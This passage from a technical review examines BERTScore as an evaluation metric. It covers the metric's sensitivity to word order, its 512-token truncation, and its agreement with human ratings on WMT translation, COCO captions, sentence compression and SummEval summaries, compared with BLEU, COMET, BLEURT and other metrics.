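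This doesn't show that BERTScore judges word order better than surface metrics do, because BLEU and METEOR also ranked every shuffled translation below the original. Shuffling is also an easy case for an encoder. It gives almost every word new neighbours and leaves no grammatical sentence, so the vectors should change a lot. Swapping the subject and object would be a harder test because the sentence stays fluent, but DEMETR doesn't include changes of that kind.

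DEMETR also includes a milder change that swaps two neighbouring words, as in "imported this into country". It groups this with other minor errors, such as typing mistakes and missing punctuation. Across the whole group, BERTScore scored the original higher than the altered version 98.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for BLEU. Any drop in score counts as a success, however small.

Machine translation systems make subtler mistakes with order. Hanna and Bojar tested BERTScore on 135 sentences whose machine translations contained at least one reordering error. BERTScore rated the corrected version above the faulty one for 97.0% of them when the reference was an independent human translation. When the corrected version was the reference, BERTScore rated the independent translation above the faulty one for only 44.4%. That is the lowest figure for any of their seven error types, though its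 difference from 50% could be due to chance.

The difference between 97.0% and 44.4% fits the argument about identical words. If an editor only moves a word, every token of the faulty translation has an exact copy in the corrected one, so the score can fall only as far as the vectors of those copies differ. The independent translation uses different words throughout, and its average rescaled score against the corrected version was 0.56 for these sentences. The penalty for bad order was often smaller than the penalty for harmless differences in wording. Some of the sentences also contained other errors, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of order.

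BLEU did worse in both settings, reaching less than 50% even in the first, so BERTScore still improves on BLEU for reordering errors.

In a similar case from the German-to-English data, the reference is "A majority of Republicans don't see Trump's temperament as a problem" and the candidate is "A majority of Republicans see Trump's temperament is not a problem". The candidate's negation is in the wrong place and the sentence is ungrammatical, but nearly all the reference's words are still there. Human raters ranked the pair 290th of 560, and BERTScore ranked it 34th.

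Hanna and Bojar's other translation test has a category that combines questions with long-distance dependencies. In "Which book did Anna say that Tom had borrowed?", for example, "which book" is the object of "borrowed", at the other end of the sentence. BERTScore scored the second correct translation above every incorrect one in 82.4% of the examples in this category, compared with an average of 75.5% across categories. This is mildly encouraging, but the percentage could come from as few as 17 examples, with 14 successes. The result also doesn't separate long-distance dependencies from ordinary questions, or from errors in word choice that are easier to detect.

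Ignoring order is an advantage in some tasks. *KPEval* (2023) examines metrics for systems that generate keyphrases, short phrases that describe the topic of a document. The order of the phrases has no meaning, but BERTScore requires joining them into a single string. Shuffling the phrases slightly lowered BERTScore's agreement with human ratings, perhaps because matching phrases tended to appear in the same order in both lists before the shuffle.

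### Classifiers that ignore word order

Research on classifiers built from the same encoders gives another reason for doubt. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned (trained further) BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on individual tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They then took examples a classifier had answered correctly, changed the word order in one sentence of each, and counted how many answers stayed the same.

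All six yes-or-no tasks had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so on most of them a classifier that rejected every shuffled sentence would keep its original answer for 50% of the examples.

| Task | Same answer after shuffling every word | Same answer after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
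| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the opinion positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

Apart from the grammar task, between about 75% and 90% of the answers stayed the same when the words were completely shuffled. Swapping two nouns changed even fewer answers, although it often changes the sentence's meaning. One example turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?".

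The task most like BERTScore's is STS-B, in which a model rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Pham and colleagues found that shuffling the words in the first sentence of each pair lowered the rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.897 to 0.878. They also found that parts of the self-attention in sentence-pair classifiers had learned to link similar words in the two sentences regardless of position, which is rather like BERTScore's matching.

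This is only indirect evidence about BERTScore, mainly because fine-tuning changes the vectors. On four of the six tasks, shuffling the surrounding words hardly changed how important individual words were to the answer. Pham and colleagues took this to mean that fine-tuning had made the vectors much less contextual than those of the original BERT. BERTScore normally uses an encoder without fine-tuning, so its vectors may depend more on word order.

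A classifier also gives only one of two answers, which may stay the same even if the vectors change a lot, whereas BERTScore averages cosines, so any change in the vectors can affect it. And a classifier may ignore word order because its task doesn't require it. On the grammar task, the same encoders rejected nearly all the shuffled sentences, so they can detect broken word order when trained on a task that requires it.

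There are still two reasons to take the results seriously. First, the maintainers of BERTScore recommend an encoder with extra training on MultiNLI, a task very similar to RTE, so its vectors may also have become less sensitive to order. Second, Pham and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT captures word order in its first three layers. BERTScore uses a much later layer, such as layer 9 of 12, where less of this information may remain. A direct test would shuffle or swap words and measure the cosines between copies of the same word at the layer BERTScore uses.

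### Longer texts

BLEU only matches runs of words up to a maximum length, whereas Zhang and colleagues say contextual embeddings can capture "dependencies of potentially unbounded length". This comparison is fair within a single sentence, since self-attention directly connects even the first and last tokens.

But a connection between distant tokens may have little effect on the score. Suppose a 500-token candidate has "he" where the reference has "she", and only a name 300 tokens earlier shows which is right. If the cosine between the two pronouns is 0.80 and nothing else changes, the F1 falls by 0.20 / 500 = 0.0004. The encoder may represent the link to the name well, but the error barely changes the score because it is averaged over 500 tokens.

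Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translated sentences, image captions, questions, and compressed versions of sentences and short paragraphs. None of these experiments shows how the distance between related words affects the metric.

He and colleagues come closer to testing distant dependencies. They took 100 passages from translated TED talks, averaging seven sentences each, and swapped random pairs of sentences to disrupt the order of events or the logic. They ran the same test on their news summaries. BERTScore passed because its score kept falling as more sentences were swapped. Some versions of BARTScore and MAUVE, two other metrics based on language models, failed.

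BERTScore can therefore change with the order of sentences, which BLEU detects only where one sentence meets the next. Passing the test requires only that the score falls, however slightly, and it is unclear why it falls. Moving a sentence changes the position of every token in it, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions with the most influence on cosines correlate strongly with position. Some of the drop might therefore come from the move itself rather than from the broken logic. To check, one could switch sentences whose order doesn't matter and see whether the score falls just as much.

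The TED passages are well within the encoder's limit, since paragraphs of seven or eight sentences in another of He and colleagues' datasets have about 256 tokens. BERT and RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens because they have no vectors for later positions, so the dependencies they capture are not "potentially unbounded" in length. The BERTScore package keeps 510 tokens of text, or roughly 400 English words. A name in the first paragraph can't affect the vector of a pronoun on the third page, because that pronoun never reaches the encoder. If two reports have the same first 510 tokens, their BERTScore is exactly 1, even if the rest of the text differs.

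Truncating long texts can also lower a score unfairly. Suppose a reference makes a point at token 480, and a wordier candidate makes the same point at token 540. The package keeps the point in the reference but cuts it from the candidate, so recall falls as if the candidate had left it out.

Users can get around the 512-token limit by splitting both texts into shorter passages and averaging their scores. They then have to decide which passages to compare, and BERTScore misses dependencies between passages because each one is encoded separately. Users can also choose an encoder that accepts longer inputs, such as XLNet, which Zhang and colleagues also tested. XLNet has no built-in 512-token limit because it represents the distance between tokens instead of using a fixed set of positions. However, Zhang and colleagues chose which XLNet layer to use based on ratings of single translated sentences,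 and a different layer might work better for whole documents.

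## How well does it agree with people who judge translations?

In the 2018 translation data, BERTScore agreed with human raters better than BLEU did in almost every test. Later tests mostly confirm this, but with smaller margins, and in most of them metrics trained on human ratings agree with raters better than BERTScore does.

The WMT18 data cover 149 translation systems across 14 directions, to and from English for each of seven languages: Czech, German, Estonian, Finnish, Russian, Turkish and Chinese. The data include human scores for both single sentences and whole systems.

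Zhang and colleagues used two significance tests to compare metrics. For single sentences, they used bootstrapping, which redraws the data at random many times and checks how often one metric stays ahead of another. For whole systems, they used the Williams test, which compares two metrics' correlations with the same human scores and accounts for the correlation between the two metrics.

### Single sentences

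BERTScore's clearest success is at the segment level. These are Kendall correlations with human ratings:

| Direction | BLEU | YiSi-1 | RUSE | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.415 | 0.488 | 0.498 | 0.550 |
| Chinese to English | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.218 | 0.264 |
| Average, into English | 0.234 | 0.305 | 0.325 | 0.365 |
| English to Turkish | 0.261 | 0.418 | – | 0.399 |
| Average, from English | 0.383 | 0.484 | – | 0.515 |

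A metric with a Kendall correlation of τ orders a fraction (1 + τ) / 2 of the pairs of translations the same way as the raters. For German to English, that is 77.5% for BERTScore, 74.9% for RUSE and 70.8% for BLEU. For Chinese to English, BERTScore agrees with the raters on only 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages cover only the easier pairs, because WMT at that time left out pairs of translations with similar human scores.

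YiSi-1 in this table is the 2018 version, which matches words using a fixed vector for each word. Its gain over BLEU is a little over half of BERTScore's for translations into English, and about three quarters for translations from English. Contextual embeddings can therefore explain only part of BERTScore's improvement.

RUSE combines three pretrained sentence-embedding models and is trained on human ratings. BERTScore beat it in all seven translation directions into English, the only ones RUSE covered. This seemed to support the decision not to train BERTScore on human ratings, but the two metrics also used different underlying models. Later metrics that used encoders like BERTScore's, but trained on human ratings, showed how much the training itself could add.

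### Whole systems, and the trouble with having five of them

At the system level, existing metrics already agreed closely with human scores, so BERTScore had little room to improve on them. For the 16 German-to-English systems, the Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.999 for BERTScore, 0.997 for RUSE and 0.971 for BLEU. For English to Czech, it was 0.997 for BERTScore and 0.995 for BLEU.

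The exception is Turkish to English, which had only five systems. There, BERTScore F1 fell to 0.499 and recall to 0.054, while BLEU had 0.657. The second column below comes from a test with 10,000 "hybrid" systems. Zhang and colleagues made each hybrid by randomly choosing one real system's output for every sentence.

| Metric | Five real systems | Hybrid systems |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.958 | 0.881 |
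| RUSE | 0.853 | 0.780 |
| BLEU | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.791 | 0.846 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.054 | 0.540 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.499 | 0.760 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.826 | 0.453 |

A single system can greatly change a correlation calculated over only five. Suppose people give five systems average scores of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and a metric gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54, so the correlation is 1. If the metric gives the last system 0.50 instead, the correlation drops to 0.24. With 16 systems spaced in the same way, scoring the best system 0.04 too low leaves the correlation at 0.98.

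A correlation of 0.499 over five systems has an approximate 95% confidence interval of -0.68 to 0.96. Even the gap between BERTScore's 0.499 and YiSi-1's 0.958 wasn't significant in the Williams test.

Other results also suggest that the low figure is mostly due to chance. Weak encoding of Turkish can't explain it, since both the candidate and the reference are in English. On single sentences from the same direction, BERTScore's correlation was 0.292, twice BLEU's 0.145. In the hybrid test, F1 did better than BLEU instead of worse, and idf weighting hurt a great deal instead of helping a great deal. That test is weak evidence, though, because all 10,000 hybrids recombine sentences from the same five systems.

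*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on metrics, discusses sensitivity to sample size as one reason published correlations with human judgment are so inconsistent. A small sample can make a metric look better than it is, as with BLEU's correlation of 0.99 over five systems in its original test.

### Picking the best system

Developers usually want to know which of their systems is best, and a metric that correlates highly with human scores can still give another system the highest score. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew 100 hybrid systems at random and checked whether the system with the highest metric score also had the highest human score. They repeated this 100,000 times for each translation direction. Picking a system at random would succeed 1% of the time.

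| Direction | BLEU | YiSi-1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 80.3% | 80.9% | 82.4% |
| Czech to English | 13.4% | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| English to German | 61.0% | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| English to Estonian | 61.8% | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| English to Finnish | 8.8% | 23.0% | 8.2% |
| English to Turkish | 2.9% | 39.8% | 3.1% |

BERTScore F1 beat BLEU in 13 of the 14 translation directions, but often by very little. For translation into English, it identified the best system 47.8% of the time on average, compared with 44.8% for BLEU and 47.7% for RUSE. For translation from English, the averages were 41.9% for BERTScore, 36.1% for BLEU and 46.9% for YiSi-1, which was far ahead in Finnish and Turkish.

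The choice between precision, recall and F1 can matter more than the choice of metric. In English-to-Turkish translation, BERTScore precision identified the best system 37.2% of the time, compared with about 3% for recall and F1. Zhang and colleagues still recommend F1 because it was the most reliable across all their tests.

In this test, choosing a system that is almost as good as the best one counts as a complete failure. Among 100 mixtures of the same few systems, many must be nearly equal in quality, which probably explains some of the very low percentages.

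### A test with 4,380 systems

A much larger study, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), addressed the shortage of systems by using 2.3 million human judgments of 4,380 systems across 232 translation directions. Microsoft had collected the judgments while deciding which translation models to release. Paid bilingual annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference.

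The WMT18 raters compared translations with the reference, as BERTScore does, so a translation that happened to resemble the reference could get a higher score from both. Microsoft's annotators couldn't favour a translation for that reason.

Kocmi and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, the percentage of system pairs for which the metric and the annotators agree on which system is better. They compared only systems that the same annotators had rated on the same sentences. The second column of figures keeps the pairs where the human scores differ significantly (p below 0.05), and the third keeps the closer contests among those (p between 0.001 and 0.05):

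| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significantly different pairs | 541 closer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 81.0% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% |

On the significantly different pairs, BERTScore ranked the worse system higher about 134 times, compared with about 203 for BLEU and about 60 for COMET. BERTScore made a third fewer mistakes than BLEU, but more than twice as many as COMET. The first column understates every metric's accuracy because it includes many pairs so close that the human ranking is partly chance.

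Kocmi and colleagues used multilingual BERT for BERTScore, and a stronger encoder might have narrowed the gap to COMET. Even so, their study provides some of the best evidence on the three metrics, because it is large and none of the three was Microsoft's own. Kocmi and colleagues recommend COMET as the main metric and a surface metric such as chrF, which compares runs of characters, as a second. They advise against using BLEU at all.

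### How COMET and BLEURT learn from ratings

BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT all start with a pretrained encoder. BERTScore uses the encoder's vectors as they are, while COMET and BLEURT add a small network that turns the vectors into a single score. Training on translations that people have rated then adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the added network to bring the predicted scores closer to the human ones.

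BLEURT processes the candidate and the reference together, so self-attention can compare their words directly. It predicts the score from the vector of a special marker that represents the whole pair. Its developers trained the BLEURT-20 version on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2019. They added artificial examples of the extremes, with exact copies of the reference as perfect translations and random tokens as catastrophic ones.

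COMET also takes the source sentence as input, whereas BERTScore compares the candidate only with the reference. COMET computes one vector each for the source, the candidate and the reference, and predicts the score from all three. The source can help COMET score a good translation accurately when the reference is loose or wrong. The standard 2022 version uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and was trained mainly on WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2019.

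A metric trained on human ratings can learn which differences matter to raters. BERTScore is not trained on ratings, so it cannot learn that raters accept a synonym but penalize a wrong word whose vector is just as similar. But a trained metric also learns its raters' habits and the kinds of text they rated, so it may do worse in unfamiliar domains.

### Why expert error annotation replaced crowd ratings

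As translation systems improved, crowd ratings became too unreliable to test metrics with. In *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) found that the ordinary WMT ratings ranked professional human translations below many machine translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. Most automatic metrics agreed with experts better than these ratings did, so a metric that was more accurate than the crowd could get a lower score when tested against crowd ratings.

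The organisers of the yearly WMT metrics task switched to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators or trained raters, who can see the surrounding document, mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. In the version Google used, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a completely garbled passage 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor errors scores 7, and a perfect one scores 0.

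Experts also disagree with each other. When Google's and Unbabel's annotators marked the same 5,056 translated segments of TED talks, their scores had a correlation of only 0.212. The two groups used slightly different rules, but annotators within Google's group also often disagreed about where the errors were. The rankings of whole systems were much more stable.

This limits how well any metric can do on single segments. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) therefore ranks human annotators alongside the metrics on WMT data, to show how much agreement one could expect from a person.

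### BERTScore's place from 2021 to 2024

BERTScore has been one of the baselines in at least four of the five WMT metrics tasks from 2021 to 2025. Its official results for three of those years, with COMET's primary entry or baseline for comparison, are:

| Year and measure | BERTScore | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, pairwise accuracy on news | 0.745 (7th of 18) | 0.741 (9th) | 0.713 (12th) |
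| 2022, average rank (lower is better) | 3.88 (14th of 20) | 5.31 (19th) | 1.32 (2nd) |
| 2024, average of six tests | 0.617 (18th of 26) | 0.589 (23rd) | 0.688 (7th) |

The top eight metrics in the 2021 result were statistically tied, so it is weaker evidence for BERTScore than it looks. The order was different on TED talks, where COMET came first with 0.773, BLEU fourth with 0.741 and BERTScore sixth with 0.721. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the news systems, BERTScore's accuracy fell from 0.745 to 0.621, while the best trained metric's accuracy rose to 0.784. An excellent human translation may use quite different words from the reference, which lowers its BERTScore.

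BERTScore's accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of reference. For English to German in 2021, the organisers had two references that experts rated as almost equally good. BERTScore's accuracy was 0.94 with one of them, the highest of any metric, and 0.77 with the other, which put it tenth. COMET's accuracy fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. The organisers couldn't explain the difference. For Chinese TED talks, replacing a reference full of errors with a good one raised BERTScore's accuracy from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.69.

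One of the 2021 tests used real translations in which a system had reversed a negation or the sentiment of a sentence. BERTScore scored the faulty translation below another system's translation without such an error in 124 of 177 cases (70%). Trained metrics did no better, with 119 correct for BLEURT and 117 for COMET. In DEMETR, where the two texts differed only in the negation, BERTScore scored the faulty one lower 99.6% of the time.

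To separate the metrics more clearly, Freitag, Rei and colleagues ranked them in 201 settings that varied the language, type of text and measure of agreement, then averaged the ranks (*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, 2022). Trained metrics ranked highest, and BERTScore ranked well below them but above BLEU and chrF. Several organisers work at Google and Unbabel, which develop the trained metrics BLEURT and COMET, but earlier data from Microsoft had shown the same order.

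In 2024, most of the systems under test were large language models or other strong translators, which made the differences harder to detect. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, used two measures:

- **For systems**, soft pairwise accuracy compares how certain the humans and the metric are. For each pair of systems, it takes a p-value from the human scores and one from the metric's scores, and gives 1 minus the difference between them. If the two p-values are 0.03 and 0.10, the result is 0.93.
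- **For segments**, the measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric orders as the experts do. Ties count, so a metric gets credit for treating two equally good translations as equal.

The table includes GEMBA-ESA, a language-model judge that lists a translation's errors before scoring it. The last row is a "sentinel", a metric that the organisers included as a check. Its only input is the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score.

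| Metric | Systems: German | Systems: Spanish | Systems: Chinese | Segments: German | Segments: Spanish | Segments: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-ESA | 0.793 | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.507 | 0.683 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.813 | 0.482 | 0.683 | 0.496 |
| BERTScore | 0.749 | 0.587 | 0.799 | 0.435 | 0.682 | 0.451 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.406 | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |

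(The German and Spanish translations are from English, and the Chinese ones are from Japanese.)

On individual segments, BERTScore is barely better than a sentinel metric that doesn't distinguish one translation from another. For German, BERTScore gets 0.435 and the sentinel gets 0.429. Every metric scores high for Spanish, mainly because so many of the translations were equally good that calling every comparison a tie is right 68% of the time. BERTScore still ranks German and Chinese translation systems fairly well, but it ranks Spanish systems no better than the sentinel does.

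Another sentinel, which is given only the candidate, finished 12th overall, six places above BERTScore. It had learned from earlier human ratings what good and bad translations tend to look like. Its higher rank shows how little BERTScore's comparison with a reference contributed on these data. The sentinel still isn't a sensible metric, since it would presumably give a high score to a fluent translation of the wrong text.

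The organisers also estimated how far apart two systems' raw BERTScores must be for an 80% chance that the experts' scores differ significantly. The difference was about 0.010 for German, 0.018 for Spanish and 0.013 for Chinese. In a test on the BERTScore values themselves, differences of 0.003 to 0.004 were usually enough to be significant, so a statistically significant gain in BERTScore can be too small for experts to notice. These thresholds are rough and apply only to the encoders used for those languages.

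### The surprise of 2025

In the 2025 task, language-model judges led at the system level, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). But at the segment level, the top three groups consisted of YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, ahead of the trained metrics that had recently beaten them. Competing metrics included MetricX-25, a fine-tuned version of Google's multilingual language model Gemma 3, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025).

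Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The test had changed in several ways at once. It covered 16 language pairs instead of three, including pairs with Bhojpuri or Maasai, for which the data used to train metrics probably contains few or no ratings. The texts were longer, and the organisers had chosen them because they were hard to translate.

The human scores were also different. For 14 of the pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation, in which they marked the errors and then chose an overall score from 0 to 100. These scores rarely tie, whereas language-model judges often give several translations the same score. Those ties could make the judges lose many segment-level comparisons, but they wouldn't explain why the trained metrics did badly.

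The selection of segments may also have helped the older metrics. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the texts that the systems translated most differently, as measured by chrF. A metric that measures similarity to a reference has more differences to detect when the translations' wording varies widely. In 2024, BERTScore had done poorly on strong translations that differed in small ways.

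One year's results are not enough reason to prefer BERTScore for scoring single passages. For choosing between translation systems, the evidence since 2021 mostly favours trained metrics and, more recently, language-model judges. Many of these work without a reference. In 2025, the English-to-Italian and English-to-Maasai tests had no references, so BERTScore couldn't score those translations.

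## Does the agreement hold for captions, summaries and open-ended answers?

BERTScore's agreement with human judgment on translations doesn't guarantee good agreement on captions, summaries or open-ended answers, because two good texts can have less in common when writers have more freedom over content. The source sentence fixes almost everything a translation should contain. A person captioning a photograph has to choose what to mention, a person summarising an article has to choose which facts to keep, and a person answering an open question can choose nearly everything.

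### Image captions

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on twelve systems from the 2015 captioning challenge for COCO, a large collection of photographs with about five human captions each. They used two human measures of each system's quality: how many of its captions people judged at least as good as a human caption, and how many people couldn't tell apart from a human caption. These are the Pearson correlations with the two percentages:

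| Metric | At least as good as human | Indistinguishable from human |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | -0.019 | -0.005 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| METEOR | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| SPICE | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| CharacTER | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| LEIC | 0.939 | 0.949 |
| BERTScore precision | -0.105 | -0.041 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 | 0.863 |
| BERTScore recall with idf | 0.917 | 0.889 |

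BERTScore recall agrees with human judgments of captions better than SPICE, a captioning metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations in captions. F1, the score that Zhang and colleagues generally recommend, does much worse, and six of the eight general-purpose metrics in their comparison also do better than F1.

Recall probably wins because the safest caption is a vague one. Suppose the reference is "a brown dog leaps to catch a red frisbee on the beach". The caption "a dog on a beach" is correct and every word has a good match, so its precision is high, but it leaves out what makes the picture interesting. Some invented scores show the effect:

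| Caption | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.914 |
| "a brown dog jumping for a red frisbee by the sea" | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.910 |

Most people would prefer the second caption. Recall also scores it higher, but precision scores the first much higher, and F1 scores the first slightly higher. Having five references makes the problem with precision worse, because BERTScore keeps the best score and a vague caption has five chances to match a reference.

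Idf weighting helps more with captions than with translation. In a ten-word caption, "a", "on" and "the" can make up nearly half of an unweighted average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people care more about the content words.

Twelve systems are enough to show a large difference but not a small one. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.72 to 0.98 for weighted recall and from 0.33 to 0.93 for SPICE, so BERTScore's lead over SPICE is uncertain. The gap between recall and F1 is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues also compared four versions of BERTScore on the same twelve systems, which slightly inflates the result for the best one. Because the test ranks whole systems, it doesn't measure whether BERTScore can identify a bad caption.

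LEIC has the highest correlations, but it takes the photograph as input, and its developers trained it on COCO data to recognise human captions and optimised it for this set of systems. Recall comes close without these advantages.

Newer captioning metrics often don't use references. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) argue that references are impractical in most real applications, where nobody has written captions for the images. A caption also loses precision when it includes a true detail that none of the five people who wrote the references mentioned, and better matching can't solve this problem.

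BEiTScore is a trained metric that processes the image and the caption together, and isn't a version of BERTScore despite its name. Its training data include captions with one deliberate mistake, such as a wrong number of objects or a swap of who is doing what to whom. BERTScore barely penalises many such errors. Gomes and colleagues compared BEiTScore only with other metrics that need no reference, so their results don't show how far BERTScore is behind.

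### Compressed sentences

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test on text compression, which means rewriting a sentence or short paragraph in fewer words. They used a Microsoft dataset in which people rated how well each compressed text kept the original meaning and how grammatical it was. The Pearson correlations were:

| Metric | Meaning | Grammar | Average of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
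| BERTScore precision | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| BLEU | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Recall reflects how well a compression preserves meaning, because dropping an important fact leaves some of the reference's tokens without a good match. Precision reflects grammar, probably because clumsy cutting leaves stray words, which lower precision. Precision also falls when a word's vector changes because the sentence around it no longer makes sense. Neither problem lowers recall if the reference's tokens have good matches elsewhere.

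F1 agrees best with the average of the two ratings. Its 0.56 is slightly higher than the 0.52 of the best metrics the dataset's creators had found.

The best choice of score therefore depends on which mistakes matter:

- Recall suits captions, and any task where the main risk is leaving something out.
- F1 suits translation, and compression when both meaning and grammar count, because the candidate should contain what the reference contains and little else.
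- Precision is useful as a second number, to check for padding or broken sentences, but is risky as the main score.

Recall has its own weakness, because a system can raise it by writing more. This did little harm on COCO, where captions are short, but it would matter if a developer trained a system to maximise recall.

### Summaries: agreement depends on the quality being rated

A summary can be accurate but badly organised, or fluent but about the wrong things. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, therefore had people rate four qualities separately. Three experts read summaries of 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, written by 16 models, and scored each from 1 to 5 on:

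- coherence, meaning whether the sentences build on one another
- consistency, meaning whether the article supports everything in the summary
- fluency, meaning the quality of the individual sentences
- relevance, meaning whether the summary selects the important content.

Each metric compared the summaries with eleven references per article. These are the Kendall correlations at the system level:

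| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 (two-word runs) | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.06 | -0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
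| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

BERTScore has no clear advantage over surface metrics here. On relevance, its F1 score is ahead of ROUGE-1 by about 0.01, the difference made by a single pair of systems changing places. The best metric for relevance is chrF, which only compares runs of characters. F1 is far behind ROUGE-1 on consistency and fluency.

Recall has one of the highest correlations with consistency, 0.66, but it is unlikely to be measuring factual accuracy, because it is computed without the article. Fabbri and colleagues also found that the length of the passages a summary copied from its article had a correlation of 0.65 with consistency. A summary made of copied sentences rarely contains false statements. Summary length had a correlation of 0.43, and longer summaries also tend to have higher recall. Recall may therefore just give higher scores to systems that copy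 a lot and write long summaries.

No metric did well on coherence, which fits how they work. BERTScore's matching doesn't measure whether one sentence follows from another. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) uses the same expert ratings and describes the correlations as weak for automatic metrics in general. BERTScore was one of three metrics that did somewhat better on at least some qualities.

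Who does the rating also matters. Fabbri and colleagues also had five crowd workers rate each summary, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. When one summary repeated words and phrases, the experts marked down its fluency, while the crowd workers treated the repetition as a factual problem. The experts agreed well with each other only after a second round, in which they reviewed their largest disagreements.

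### Counting facts instead of rating quality

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, used a more concrete human score. They split each reference into short facts, about ten per summary, and had four crowd workers mark which facts a reader could infer from the candidate. One reference about a football match contained 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1" and "Bayern Munich reached semi-finals". The candidate supported seven of them, so it scored 7/13, or 0.54.

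They applied this method to 25 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Eleven were extractive systems, which select sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive systems, which write new ones. ROUGE-2 agreed best with the human scores. It was significantly better than every other metric, including BERTScore, on the abstractive systems and on all 25 together. On the extractive systems alone, no metric was significantly better than the rest.

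The human score in this test is a form of recall against a single reference, so Bhandari and colleagues used BERTScore's recall rather than its F1, which should have helped BERTScore. ROUGE-2 may have succeeded because specific facts in news stories often come with fixed strings of words, such as "Bayern Munich" or "Champions League". A candidate that contains the same string probably contains the fact. BERTScore also gives partial credit for any other football team or competition.

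The same metrics ranked differently on older data. On summaries from contests in 2008 and 2009, MoverScore and a metric that compares the frequencies of two-word sequences did best. BERTScore's correlation with human judgment on individual summaries was negative for the 2009 data but moderately good for the other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that no metric is best on every dataset, and that designers can overfit a metric to the data they test it on.

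### Wide margins of error

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, estimated how much of this variation is chance by repeatedly redrawing both the systems and the articles at random. For ROUGE-2 on the SummEval ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the system-level Kendall correlation ran from -0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. The intervals for the other metrics were similarly wide, so many of the differences in the SummEval table could be due to chance.

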